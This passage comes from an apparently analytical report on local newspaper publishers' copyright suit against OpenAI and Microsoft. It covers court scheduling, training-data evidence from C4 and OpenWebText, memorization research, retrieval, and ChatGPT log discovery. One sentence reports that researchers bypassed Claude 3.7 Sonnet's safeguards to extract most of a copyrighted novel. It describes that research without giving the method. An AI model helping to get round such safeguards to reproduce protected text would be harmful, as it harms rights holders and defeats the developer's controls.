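Consolidation also shifts power among the plaintiffs' lawyers. A law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* expected the New York plaintiffs to have more say over discovery than those from California. Plaintiffs who arrive later have even less influence, since earlier plaintiffs' lawyers have already chosen the witnesses and written the main briefs. Michael Kaufman, a law school dean, thought having everyone before one judge made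 an overall settlement more likely. That could help small publishers if the settlement included them.

### How the later cases are put on hold

Stein has handled later suits in much the same way each time. On 11 December 2025, he gave California Newspapers Partnership and its co-plaintiffs until 22 December to explain in writing why he should not stay, or pause, their suit. *Order* (Stein, 2025) proposed a stay until he had resolved the summary judgment motions in four cases, those of *The New York Times*, the *Daily News* group, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. He asked *U.S. News & World Report* the same question, and both sets of plaintiffs agreed to a stay, according to *U.S. News & World Report, California Newspapers agree to stay lawsuits* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

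The suits by Encyclopaedia Britannica and Gracenote, a Nielsen company that sells data about television, film and music, show what such a stay involves. Stein approved it on 21 April 2026 at the joint request of the parties. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* reproduces the terms for Britannica:

- All proceedings and deadlines stop until Stein resolves the summary judgment motions in the active cases.
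- Within 30 days of those rulings, the parties file a joint report proposing what should happen next.
- In the meantime, either side can ask the judge to lift the stay if it has a good reason.

If the publishers' case were stayed on those terms and Stein ruled on 1 March 2027, the parties would have until 31 March to file their report. They would turn to any motion to dismiss, and to discovery, only after that. *The New York Times* took a little over 32 months from its complaint to its summary judgment motion. At that pace, the publishers would reach the same stage near the end of 2029, although they could probably move faster because much of the evidence about OpenAI's training has already been gathered.

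Waiting has advantages for a company as small as the owner of *The Rye Record*. Other plaintiffs pay to fight over fair use, and because the publishers have already filed their claims, further delay does not make those claims too late. The main drawback is that the publishers cannot get their own evidence during a stay. They say only OpenAI has further information about whether ChatGPT has reproduced their articles, so their case would still lack that evidence.

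### Where the publishers' case stands

On 29 June 2026, a federal judge in New York asked the publishers to explain why their suit should not be stayed until the summary judgment motions in the consolidated litigation were resolved, according to Mealey's *Judge: Publishers Must Explain Why AI Copyright Suit Should Not Be Stayed* (2026). The judge was very likely Stein, whose orders of the previous December closely match this request.

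Published reports do not show how the publishers answered or whether the judge then stayed the case, No. 26-cv-5320. Nor do they show whether it has formally joined the consolidated litigation or whether the publishers have amended their complaint. A stay is the most likely outcome, because *U.S. News & World Report*, the California group, Britannica and Gracenote all agreed to one, and the publishers would have had trouble explaining why they should be treated differently. They sued later than any of those four, when the active cases were only ten weeks from summary judgment.

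### The summary judgment timetable

The schedule for the active cases has slipped repeatedly. In March 2026 the parties asked for three more weeks, which moved the last briefs from 16 October to 6 November. Lee wrote in *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) that this made a decision in 2026 less likely. Stein later allowed another two weeks, so the final replies would be due around 20 November.

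OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs all filed summary judgment motions on 4 September, the same day *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* sued. OpenAI asked Stein to rule that its training was fair use and that the copyright management information claim fails. Microsoft asked for judgment on all the claims against it by *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* group. The news plaintiffs asked him to find the companies liable and reject the fair use defence. On 23 October they filed a 76-page brief opposing the companies' motions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

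The claims against OpenAI over retrieval, which the parties often call grounding, and the text of ChatGPT's answers are on a separate schedule. In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and deleting important evidence (Copyhype, 2026). In September they sought summary judgment on retrieval and outputs only against Microsoft, and said the same claims against OpenAI had to wait until the court decided the July request.

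Stein then gave the news plaintiffs until 25 November 2026 to ask for summary judgment against OpenAI on those claims. OpenAI's response is due on 11 December and any reply on 18 December, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The publishers complain about retrieval as well as training, so a ruling on training alone would leave a large part of their case undecided.

Only one ruling on the summary judgment record has been reported since September, and it was minor. Stein struck out a paper about market "dilution", the theory that AI-generated text floods the market for human writing, and an expert report that relied on it. OpenAI had requested this, and the plaintiffs did not oppose it. Stein must also decide whether to accept dozens of briefs from outsiders. Lee first counted 52, then 51, including one of his own.

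No decision on the main motions has been reported. Both companies asked for oral argument, but as of September Stein had not scheduled it. Axios reported that month that he was expected to decide "in the coming months" whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. Briefs are due until 18 December, so a full decision before the new year looks very unlikely.

### What a ruling would mean for the publishers

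Stein's rulings in those cases will not formally bind the publishers. In *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that, with a few exceptions, a judgment binds only the parties to a case. Sharing a judge or a legal theory with an earlier plaintiff is not enough to bind the publishers. Stein would not be bound by his own reasoning either, because a federal trial judge's decision is not binding precedent, even for the same judge.

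OpenAI and Microsoft have less protection from earlier rulings, because they are parties to those cases. Under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a new plaintiff can sometimes stop a defendant from reopening an issue it has already lost. The issue must be the same, and the earlier court must have decided it in a final judgment, so a ruling that merely sends fair use to a jury would not count. The Supreme Court also told judges to be wary of plaintiffs who could easily have joined the earlier case but chose to wait and see. OpenAI could make that argument against publishers who sued two and a half years after *The New York Times*.

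In practice, Stein's reasoning would carry great weight if he also decides the publishers' case, though more on some issues than on others. OpenAI presumably used the same software to extract text from a weekly in Idaho as from *The New York Times*, so if Stein finds that OpenAI did not intend to hide or assist infringement when it removed CMI, the 30 publishers with only that claim would have little left to argue. The publishers could more easily distinguish their case on fair use, which depends partly on harm to the market for the original work. *The New York Times* has growing revenue and millions of subscribers, and a small-town paper might be able to prove losses that the *Times* could not.

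A ruling might also not cover the newest models. When Ziff Davis joined the litigation, Stein stayed its claims over models not already in the case, including OpenAI's o1 series. The newspaper publishers say that the copying continues and that ChatGPT runs on GPT-5.5, so they could argue that a decision about older models does not settle their whole case.

A ruling on appeal would affect the publishers' case more than any ruling by Stein. The federal appeals court in New York sets binding precedent for the Manhattan court, so its view of fair use would govern the case even though the publishers took no part in the appeal. But if their case is on hold on the same terms as Britannica's, the pause would end once Stein ruled on the motions. OpenAI, Microsoft or the publishers would have to ask for more time if they wanted to wait for the appeals court.

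## What evidence is there that the newspapers' articles were used for training?

The publishers have never seen OpenAI's training data. A consultant to their lawyers instead searched two public datasets that resemble it and found text from the newspapers' websites in both. That makes it very likely that OpenAI copied some of the newspapers' articles for the models it released in 2019 and 2020. It does not establish which articles, and it is weak evidence about the models OpenAI sells today.

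The argument by Richner Communications and the other publishers has five steps:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a dataset called WebText. It trained GPT-3 largely on an expanded version, WebText2, and a filtered copy of the Common Crawl web archive.
2. OpenWebText is a public imitation of WebText, and C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl.
3. Both public datasets contain text from the newspapers' websites.
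4. OpenAI's own datasets therefore probably contained it too.
5. OpenAI has kept using those datasets for its later models.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

The evidence begins with OpenAI's own papers. To build WebText, the company collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 "karma", a score based on other users' votes. OpenAI used the score as a simple sign that someone had found the page worth reading. It started with 45 million links and ended up with slightly more than 8 million documents after removing duplicates and cleaning up the text. A local newspaper's story could get in only if someone posted it on Reddit and a few other users voted for it.

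GPT-3 needed far more text, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, lists five datasets totaling about 499 billion tokens. Filtered Common Crawl supplied 410 billion and WebText2 19 billion, and the rest came from books and Wikipedia. The Common Crawl archive goes back to 2008, and OpenAI used 41 of its monthly snapshots, from 2016 to 2019. The archive includes some paywalled articles because Common Crawl's software never runs the code that checks for a subscription, according to PPC Land.

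OpenAI has since confirmed part of this in court. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed ten weeks after the publishers sued, OpenAI says it trained on filtered Common Crawl and on datasets it built from other websites. It says both included some news articles, but does not say whose. It also says it wanted a broad range of text and did not target news, whereas the publishers say it built WebText by picking out high-quality sources such as news sites. This disagreement hardly matters for infringement, since a company that copies much of the web also copies the newspapers on it.

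### What the consultant found

OpenAI had not released WebText, so the researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made OpenWebText in 2019 by following the method OpenAI had published. Google researchers made C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) to train a Google model. They built it by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019 for usable English text.

The publishers say their consultant found "millions of tokens" from their websites in OpenWebText and "more than 115 million" in C4. They give a figure for each company. The table shows the largest and smallest contributors and all five registration publishers, the only ones suing for infringement.

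| Publisher | Tokens in C4 | Tokens in OpenWebText | Registration publisher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ogden Newspapers | 71,039,148 | None listed | No |
| CherryRoad Media | 15,854,582 | 550,205 | No |
| AIM Media Midwest | 15,119,562 | 158,658 | No |
| WEHCO Newspapers | 6,346,220 | 179,415 | No |
| Richner Communications | 2,963,190 | None listed | No |
| Newspapers of New Hampshire | 2,346,200 | 142,467 | Yes |
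| Arkansas Democrat-Gazette | 2,096,772 | 138,144 | Yes |
| Concord Publishing House | 1,976,747 | None listed | Yes |
| H.S. Gere & Sons | 1,207,887 | 106,853 | Yes |
| AIM Media Indiana | 1,487 | 891,256 | No |
| The New Mexican | 334 | 14,848 | Yes |
| The other 24 publishers | 10,262,785 | 1,198,311 | No |
| **Sum of all rows** | **129,214,914** | **3,380,157** | |

The C4 figures add up to about 129 million tokens. The publishers' total of "more than 115 million" is still true, but it is odd for plaintiffs to understate their own evidence by 14 million tokens. Perhaps the number dates from a draft with fewer plaintiffs. WEHCO's figure may double count text from the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, which it owns, but this would account for only 2.1 million tokens. One paragraph earlier, the publishers put their text in OpenAI's version of Common Crawl at "tens of millions of tokens". None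 of this defeats their case, but it does suggest that nobody checked the numbers as closely as OpenAI's experts will.

Ogden accounts for 55 percent of the C4 total, and Ogden, CherryRoad and AIM Media Midwest together account for 79 percent. None of the three is suing for infringement. The registration publishers account for 6 percent, or about 7.6 million tokens.

The New Mexican has the weakest evidence. Its 334 tokens in C4 amount to about 250 words, less than half of a 600-word article. OpenWebText has more of its text, enough for about 19 articles of that length. AIM Media Indiana has more text in OpenWebText than any other plaintiff but almost none in C4. Differences this large suggest that a newspaper's presence in a dataset depends heavily on which pages a crawler fetched in a given month, what the filters removed and what Reddit users happened to share.

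#### From tokens to articles

The publishers allege that OpenAI and Microsoft copied hundreds of thousands of articles. The newspapers' text in C4 would make roughly 160,000 articles if the average article had 600 words (about 800 tokens), or 200,000 if it had about 485 words, which is plausible for local papers. GPT-3 also drew on 41 snapshots of the web, compared with only one for C4, so the publishers' figure is reasonable, though they have not demonstrated it.

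But the consultant counted text by website, so the totals may include press releases, event listings and other material that the newspapers do not own or never registered. The registration publishers' 7.6 million tokens would make about 9,500 articles, and they can probably sue over fewer than that.

The publishers' strongest evidence about particular articles is an exhibit showing how pieces from the *Long Island Herald* and the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* appear in C4, without their bylines or copyright notices. Google's researchers compiled C4, so the exhibit proves that they had those articles, but not that OpenAI trained on them.

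### How much of the training data was theirs

C4 contains about 156 billion tokens, so the newspapers' websites supplied about 0.08 percent of it, and the registration publishers supplied about 0.005 percent. In its 2023 complaint, *The New York Times* counted 100 million tokens in C4 from its own website, more than three quarters of the total for all the local publishers. The local publishers supplied about 0.04 percent of OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens.

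If the newspapers made up the same share of GPT-3's Common Crawl data as they did of C4, they contributed about 340 million of its 410 billion tokens. GPT-3 did not necessarily train on all of them, because OpenAI used less than half of the Common Crawl data during training, though it went through WebText2 almost three times. OpenAI may therefore have stored an article from the Common Crawl portion without training GPT-3 on it. Adding the article to the dataset was still copying, but GPT-3 could not have memorized an article it never processed.

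To prove infringement, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant copied its work, however small a share of the defendant's collection that work makes up. But the low percentages weaken the publishers' claim that their journalism was "essential" to the growth of OpenAI and Microsoft. A model trained without 0.08 percent of its text would probably perform about as well, although it might answer questions about places such as Wheeling or Cape Girardeau less accurately.

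### How closely the public datasets match OpenAI's

OpenWebText is a good substitute for WebText because its makers used the same method. The two do not match exactly, because OpenWebText's makers collected the pages later, when some had changed or disappeared, and cleaned the text separately. An article in OpenWebText was probably in WebText too, but a court could not assume that for every article.

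The publishers could have used more direct evidence. OpenAI published a list of the 1,000 websites that appear most often in WebText, and *The New York Times* used that list in its complaint. The local publishers do not cite it, perhaps because none of their sites is large enough to be on it. OpenAI also released a sample of about 250,000 WebText documents. If OpenWebText is a fair guide, around 130 of those should come from the publishers' websites. Finding even one would have been better evidence than any token count. The publishers state as fact that WebText includes works owned by many of them, but their evidence for this is the count from OpenWebText.

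C4 is a much weaker substitute for OpenAI's version of Common Crawl because Google and OpenAI filtered the archive differently. Google's researchers applied simple rules, such as dropping lines that did not end in a punctuation mark. OpenAI trained a program to score each page by how much it resembled text the company already considered good, including WebText, and kept mostly high-scoring pages.

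OpenAI also discarded far more. Google got the 156 billion tokens in C4 from one monthly snapshot, while OpenAI got 410 billion from 41 snapshots, or about 10 billion from each, partly because it removed pages that recurred from month to month. If, as a crude estimate, only one in 15 of the articles in C4 also passed OpenAI's filter, GPT-3's training data would still include about 600 articles from the registration publishers, though nobody outside OpenAI could identify them.

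News articles may have passed OpenAI's filter more often than the average web page, since they are edited prose of the kind it was designed to select. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. It favoured papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Professional local papers are a different case, but the result is a reason not to assume that a rural weekly's articles passed as often as a big-city daily's.

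The publishers could fill much of this gap in the evidence without OpenAI's help. Common Crawl's archive is public, and anyone can look up which pages it captured from a website in a given month, so the publishers could check the 2016 to 2019 snapshots for each registered article. An article missing from all of them could not have reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl. If an article was there, the only open question would be whether it passed OpenAI's filter.

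The evidence so far is strong that OpenAI copied something from these newspapers as a group, but weak that it copied any particular article. That should be enough at the start of a case. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York allowed plaintiffs to plead facts on information and belief when only the defendant has access to them. To win on infringement, the five registration publishers will have to prove that OpenAI copied specific registered works, and they cannot prove that with C4.

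### Models after GPT-3

ChatGPT no longer runs on GPT-2 or GPT-3. The publishers allege that OpenAI has kept using WebText, WebText2 and Common Crawl to train its later models, but they have no training dataset for those models to search and plead this on information and belief. They also note that each new model has had more parameters, but that alone doesn't show what text OpenAI used.

The publishers blame the gap on OpenAI's secrecy, and they are partly right. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave no details of how the company had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. The document it published for GPT-5 in 2025 was mostly about safety tests and contained very little on training data. But the secrecy began later than the publishers claim. They date it to GPT-3 in 2020, yet their own account of what went into that model comes from the paper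 OpenAI published about it.

Evidence from the older cases partly fills the gap. According to PPC Land, the news plaintiffs told Judge Sidney Stein in September that OpenAI used WebText2 for both GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and Common Crawl from GPT-3 onward. If they are right, the first version of ChatGPT, which launched on GPT-3.5 in November 2022, was trained on datasets much like the ones the consultant searched. OpenAI's own September memorandum describes filtered Common Crawl as a source for its language models in general.

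Neither filing shows that the local papers' articles went into GPT-5.5, the model the publishers say ChatGPT was using when they sued. OpenAI had good reasons to keep reusing text it had already collected and cleaned, but it could also have dropped some sources or replaced them with licensed material, especially after *The New York Times* sued.

The newspapers' server logs may hold some evidence about the later period. Web servers usually record which programs request their pages, and OpenAI's crawler for training data, GPTBot, identifies itself by name. The publishers accuse OpenAI of secretly crawling their websites but do not cite any server logs. Many sites delete logs after a few weeks or months, and a small paper may never have kept them. A logged GPTBot visit would show that OpenAI itself fetched a page, but not that it trained a model on it.

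### What discovery has produced in the older cases

The five news plaintiffs have been able to inspect OpenAI's training data, but they say getting useful results was slow and expensive. This is one side's account of the dispute, from a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to the motion, *The New York Times* first asked in February 2024 for records of its articles in the training data. That September, OpenAI told the court it had no efficient way to search the datasets. It offered to let the plaintiffs search them on its laptops, in one room in San Francisco.

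The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts flew across the country to do this and reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run itself.

The News Plaintiffs now cite testimony from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI representative, to argue that OpenAI could search its data all along and had already searched for their content. The court had ordered a second deposition after finding Monaco poorly prepared for the first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the testimony shows OpenAI could have provided data the plaintiffs had long wanted, but also that the public version is largely redacted, so outsiders cannot check what Monaco said.

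#### Deleted data

The erased search results were the plaintiffs' work, not OpenAI's training data, and erasing them wasted time more than it destroyed evidence. The July motion also accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of ChatGPT conversations, but those are evidence of the chatbot's output rather than of what the models were trained on.

The dispute over deleted training data concerns books. Authors in the consolidated litigation accuse OpenAI of training on pirated books from a "shadow library", an unauthorized online collection. OpenAI later deleted the books, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over its internal communications with lawyers about why, according to The Spokesman-Review. As of July 2026, the authors were planning a motion of their own over the lost data.

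This matters less to the newspapers. Even if OpenAI had also deleted its filtered copy of Common Crawl, the publishers could rebuild much of the evidence from the original snapshots, which are public. WebText and WebText2 would be harder to replace, although OpenWebText would remain as an approximation.

#### How many articles the plaintiffs found

The five news plaintiffs are suing over more than 10.8 million works, a figure that *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) still used in November. PPC Land reported that, according to OpenAI, the plaintiffs' own experts found only 6.3 million of those works in the training data. By that account, there is no evidence that the company trained on the other 4.5 million, or about 42 percent.

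The age of the articles may explain some of the shortfall. According to OpenAI, more than 95 percent of the *New York Times* works in the case date from before November 2015, and two thirds from before 1981. Many may never have been on a web page that a crawler could copy. The registration publishers could have the same problem with old print editions, though they say they have posted some of those articles online.

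The news plaintiffs also had to decide what counts as a match, since the text in a dataset is rarely identical to the published article. *The New York Times* and the Daily News group are asking for summary judgment only on articles where the copy contains at least 80 percent of the article's three-word sequences and shares a run of 16 words with it. The sentence "The council voted to approve the budget", for example, contains five three-word sequences, from "The council voted" to "approve the budget". A 600-word article contains 598, so at least 479 would have to appear in the copy.

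The plaintiffs remove quotations before comparing the texts, so that two reporters' stories about the same speech don't match merely because both quote it. Ziff Davis uses different thresholds, including a looser one for articles that changed between versions. The news plaintiffs would leave anything below their thresholds to a jury.

#### What discovery could show in this case

A similar search for the local papers' articles could replace the token counts with a list of articles. For each registered work, it could show whether OpenAI had a copy, which dataset the copy was in and which models OpenAI trained on that dataset. It could also find the other 30 publishers' registered works. The publishers could start with the consultant's breakdown of the C4 results by web domain.

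The news plaintiffs' work would only partly help the local publishers. Their evidence about how OpenAI built its datasets applies to every newspaper, but their experts searched for their own clients' articles. Some of their findings also apply to only one plaintiff. For example, OpenAI obtained a licensed research collection of more than 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, and the local publishers do not allege anything comparable.

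The cost of a new search depends on how easily OpenAI can search its datasets. If it is as easy as the news plaintiffs say, checking a few thousand local articles should take little work. If every plaintiff has to send experts to a room in San Francisco, the cost could be more than a paper like the *Daily Hampshire Gazette* could afford alone, and the five registration publishers would have to share it or rely on their lawyers to pay.

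## Do ChatGPT and Copilot reproduce the newspapers' articles?

Nobody has publicly shown ChatGPT or Copilot reproducing an article from any of the 35 publishers. The publishers infer that it has happened, mainly because other news organizations got the chatbots to repeat their own articles. The inference is weak for text a model would have had to memorize in training, because models mostly memorize passages they have processed many times. It is more plausible for text a chatbot fetches from a newspaper's website while answering a question.

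### Two routes from a newspaper to an answer

A model can memorize an article during training if it processes the article often enough. A few opening words can then be enough for it to predict each word that follows and reproduce the passage without looking anything up. It cannot do this with articles published after its developer collected the training data.

Retrieval happens when the user asks a question. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's browsing feature, now called ChatGPT Search, has worked:

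1. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and adds context, such as the city and the date.
2. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, returns links and short snippets.
3. ChatGPT chooses the pages that look useful and requests their content.
4. The browsing feature picks out relevant excerpts and passes them to the model.
5. The model writes an answer based on the excerpts, with links to the sources.

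OpenAI says that users never see the excerpts and that the model limits how many words it takes from any one source. The publishers say that Copilot and Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that compiles longer reports, also rely on retrieval.

The law may treat the two routes differently because the copying happens at different times and for different reasons. When a model reproduces a memorized article, the output is evidence that the developer copied the article for training, and perhaps that the model itself contains a copy. Foreign courts, whose rulings don't bind a New York judge, disagreed on that last point in November 2025. A Munich court held that song lyrics memorized by OpenAI's models were copies, while the High Court in London held that an image generator that stored no pictures was not an infringing copy.

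With retrieval, the system copies a page to answer a question from its contents. The article may be only hours old, when it is worth most to the newspaper. But OpenAI has a defence for retrieval that it does not raise for training. It announced its browsing program in March 2023 and explained how to block it, and it argues that websites that didn't block the program gave an implied licence. According to PayAuthors, the news plaintiffs reply that copyright owners do not have to opt out, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. The local publishers point to their paywalls and terms of use, but do not say whether they blocked the browsing program.

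OpenAI also says that in more than 96 percent of the instances where the news plaintiffs allege that the browsing feature copied an article, the company received only a snippet from Bing and never requested the article.

### What the publishers offer instead of examples

In most of their complaint, Richner Communications and the other publishers say only that the models "likely" reproduced their articles and that the evidence "strongly suggests" it. But in the count about copyright management information, they state without qualification that ChatGPT's outputs "were often verbatim reproductions of the Publishers' works", a stronger claim that nothing in the complaint supports.

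The publishers cite a 2021 paper by Gerrit van den Burg and Christopher Williams as evidence that language models memorize text, but its experiments used models that generate images. Other research does show that language models memorize text, and the publishers could easily have cited it instead.

The publishers believe that OpenAI has taken offline the versions of ChatGPT that other newspapers tested, and they suggest it did so because of the lawsuits. That motive is doubtful because developers routinely retire old models, but a newspaper that sued in 2026 still could not repeat a 2023 test on the same version of ChatGPT.

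This does not explain why the publishers have no examples from current products. ChatGPT Search and Copilot were available to the public when the publishers sued, so someone at the *Concord Monitor* could have asked each chatbot about that morning's front page and saved the answers. The lawyers may have tried this and found nothing useful, or they may not have tried. USA Today Co., which sued in October, did include allegations about a current model.

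### What the earlier tests found

In 100 examples attached to its 2023 complaint, *The New York Times* gave GPT-4 the beginning of an article, and the model continued with long passages that closely matched the original. The newspaper also showed a more natural exchange, in which a user told ChatGPT that a paywall was blocking the article "Snow Fall" and asked for the first paragraph. ChatGPT supplied it, and then more when asked. The local publishers say such tests sometimes produced hundreds of words from one article in a single response.

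OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation". Regurgitation is the usual term for a model repeating its training text. In 2024, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce it, and that the articles were years old and had spread across many other websites.

This argument is a good answer to the charge that people use ChatGPT to read newspapers for free, since a user who can paste in half an article already has access to it. But it does little to rebut the charge that the model contains a copy, because a model can hardly produce several hundred words of an article in the right order, even in response to an odd prompt, unless it has stored them in some form.

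Both sides ran larger tests during discovery. The figures below come from OpenAI's account, and much of the news plaintiffs' own evidence is redacted.

| Who ran the test | What they did | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and collected more than 68,000 outputs | No verbatim copying |
| OpenAI's expert | Used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each outlet | On average, 2.3 percent of the text |
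| Experts for *The New York Times*, the *Daily News* group and Ziff Davis | Used more than 250 million prompts, including on non-public models and with settings unavailable in ChatGPT | Parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles; on average, less than 4.4 percent of each of those |

An average of 4.4 percent is about 26 words of a 600-word article, but a few articles could still have been extracted nearly whole. If the rate for *The New York Times* was close to the 2.6 percent ceiling, the experts extracted text from more than 150,000 of its articles.

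### Would a model memorize a small-town story?

Language models are unlikely to memorize a typical local story. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether the models continued it exactly. Exact continuations were more common with larger models, passages that appeared more times in the training data, and longer excerpts in the prompt.

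Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel estimated in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that language models generate a passage that appeared ten times in training about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

The *Mountain Home News* in Idaho has about 76,000 tokens in C4, a public dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and none listed in OpenWebText. GPT-3 was therefore probably trained on a typical story from the paper once, if at all. A famous *New York Times* investigation might appear in the training data dozens of times because other websites repost and quote it.

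More recent tests on books show the same contrast. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested had not memorized most books, although Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial models in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). They bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got it to reproduce about 96 percent of the same novel almost word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4 percent before refusing to continue.

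A commercial chatbot can contain a whole book even if its safeguards normally keep users from seeing it. But few texts are copied online as often as Harry Potter, and an article about an Idaho school board is hardly copied at all.

Models are more likely to memorize local stories that appear many times in their training data. A chain may run one story on dozens of its sites, and a local investigation may attract national attention. Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize a text, so the models that followed GPT-3 may have memorized stories that it did not. The publishers would do better to test articles like these than to assume, as they do now, that the chatbots would repeat their work in general.

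### Retrieval is the likelier route

A chatbot can retrieve a story that appears on only one web page, as is the case for much local news. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as combining facts from many sources, but it cannot do this if the *Mountain Home News* is the only paper that covered a meeting. An answer based on a single article is more likely to follow that article's order and wording.

In the clearest published example, Copilot gave a user the entire text of a *Chicago Tribune* article on 22 March 2024, the day after it went online, according to the *Daily News* group's *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026). An article that new could not have been in the model's training data, so Copilot must have retrieved it. The answer lacked the prominent link to the newspaper that an ordinary Bing search would show. In another example, Copilot reproduced nearly all of a *Daily News* story about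 the Yankees' schedule.

These examples are more than two years old, and both products have changed since. But they show that retrieval can deliver a complete article to a reader who supplied none of its text, so OpenAI's objection to contrived prompts is much less relevant.

### What the ChatGPT logs show

Logs of real conversations show what a chatbot has produced for its users, rather than what it can produce in a test. In May 2025 the news plaintiffs proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations. They later sought 120 million and then agreed to start with 20 million, according to OpenAI (2025). They estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

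OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

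By then OpenAI had delivered the logs, but with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made them unusable. It supplied a more readable version on 22 January. On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company added a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

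The conversations are not public, but the parties have disclosed some results. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim matches with the news plaintiffs' articles in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. The plaintiffs' experts reported similar or lower rates. The longest matches OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words, far shorter than the passages in the 2023 tests. In their opening reports, the experts identified 68 alleged cases across 108 million conversations, presumably the two sets of logs combined. OpenAI reports a similarly low rate for books, at most 0.00007 percent of conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

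The news plaintiffs say the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample. By their account, OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after *The New York Times* sued. They say it also replaced more than 1.7 million conversations that they had selected for the sample, some because it had deleted them and others because of a processing error. They say this left too few conversations that used retrieval, and that the larger set of older logs has no such conversations. They have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. No ruling on that request has been reported.

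Their complaint about retrieval is important because the low figures mainly reflect memorization. The experts also searched only for the articles in the lawsuit, and most of the *New York Times* articles are decades old. Few people ask a chatbot for a 1975 news story, so a low rate for such articles is little evidence of how ChatGPT handles current news.

Even a very low rate can produce many matches, because the news plaintiffs put the number of stored conversations in the tens of billions. At 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 matches with the news plaintiffs' articles. If ChatGPT repeated local articles equally often, 200,000 such articles would add a few hundred matches. The sample of 20 million conversations would probably contain one match with a local article, or none. This estimate is crude, and likely too high for stories that appeared only once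 in the training data.

Nobody is known to have searched the logs for the local publishers' articles. If their case goes ahead, they could ask to run that search on the 108 million conversations OpenAI has already prepared.

### When an answer is similar enough to infringe

An answer can infringe without being verbatim if it is "substantially similar" to the protected parts of the original. On 27 October 2025, Stein refused to dismiss the book authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their work. The authors had complained of summaries and of outlines for possible sequels. Stein relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). He decided only that a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar, so OpenAI can still contest the similarity and argue fair use.

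The ruling helps newspapers less than novelists. A summary of *A Game of Thrones* can copy protected expression even in new words, because it repeats a plot and characters that Martin invented. A summary of an article about a council meeting mostly repeats facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Loeb & Loeb note that Stein had already found in April 2025 that certain summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals.

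A ruling from another judge in the same court is more useful to the publishers. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon let news publishers proceed with a claim that the AI company Cohere's chatbot copied their articles in its answers. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), those publishers supplied 75 examples, 50 with allegedly verbatim copying and 25 that mixed copied phrases with close paraphrase. The judge accepted that answers could infringe by following an article's structure and style as well as its words.

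The local publishers' complaint includes no ChatGPT or Copilot outputs for the court to compare with their articles. OpenAI objected to the same omission in the authors' case and lost, but Stein had two outputs to examine there. If OpenAI raises the objection here, he would have none. The publishers could fix this by amending their complaint to include answers from ChatGPT Search or Copilot that closely track their articles. For the infringement claims, those articles would have to be ones that the five registration publishers have registered.

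## Can the claim over removed bylines and copyright notices succeed?

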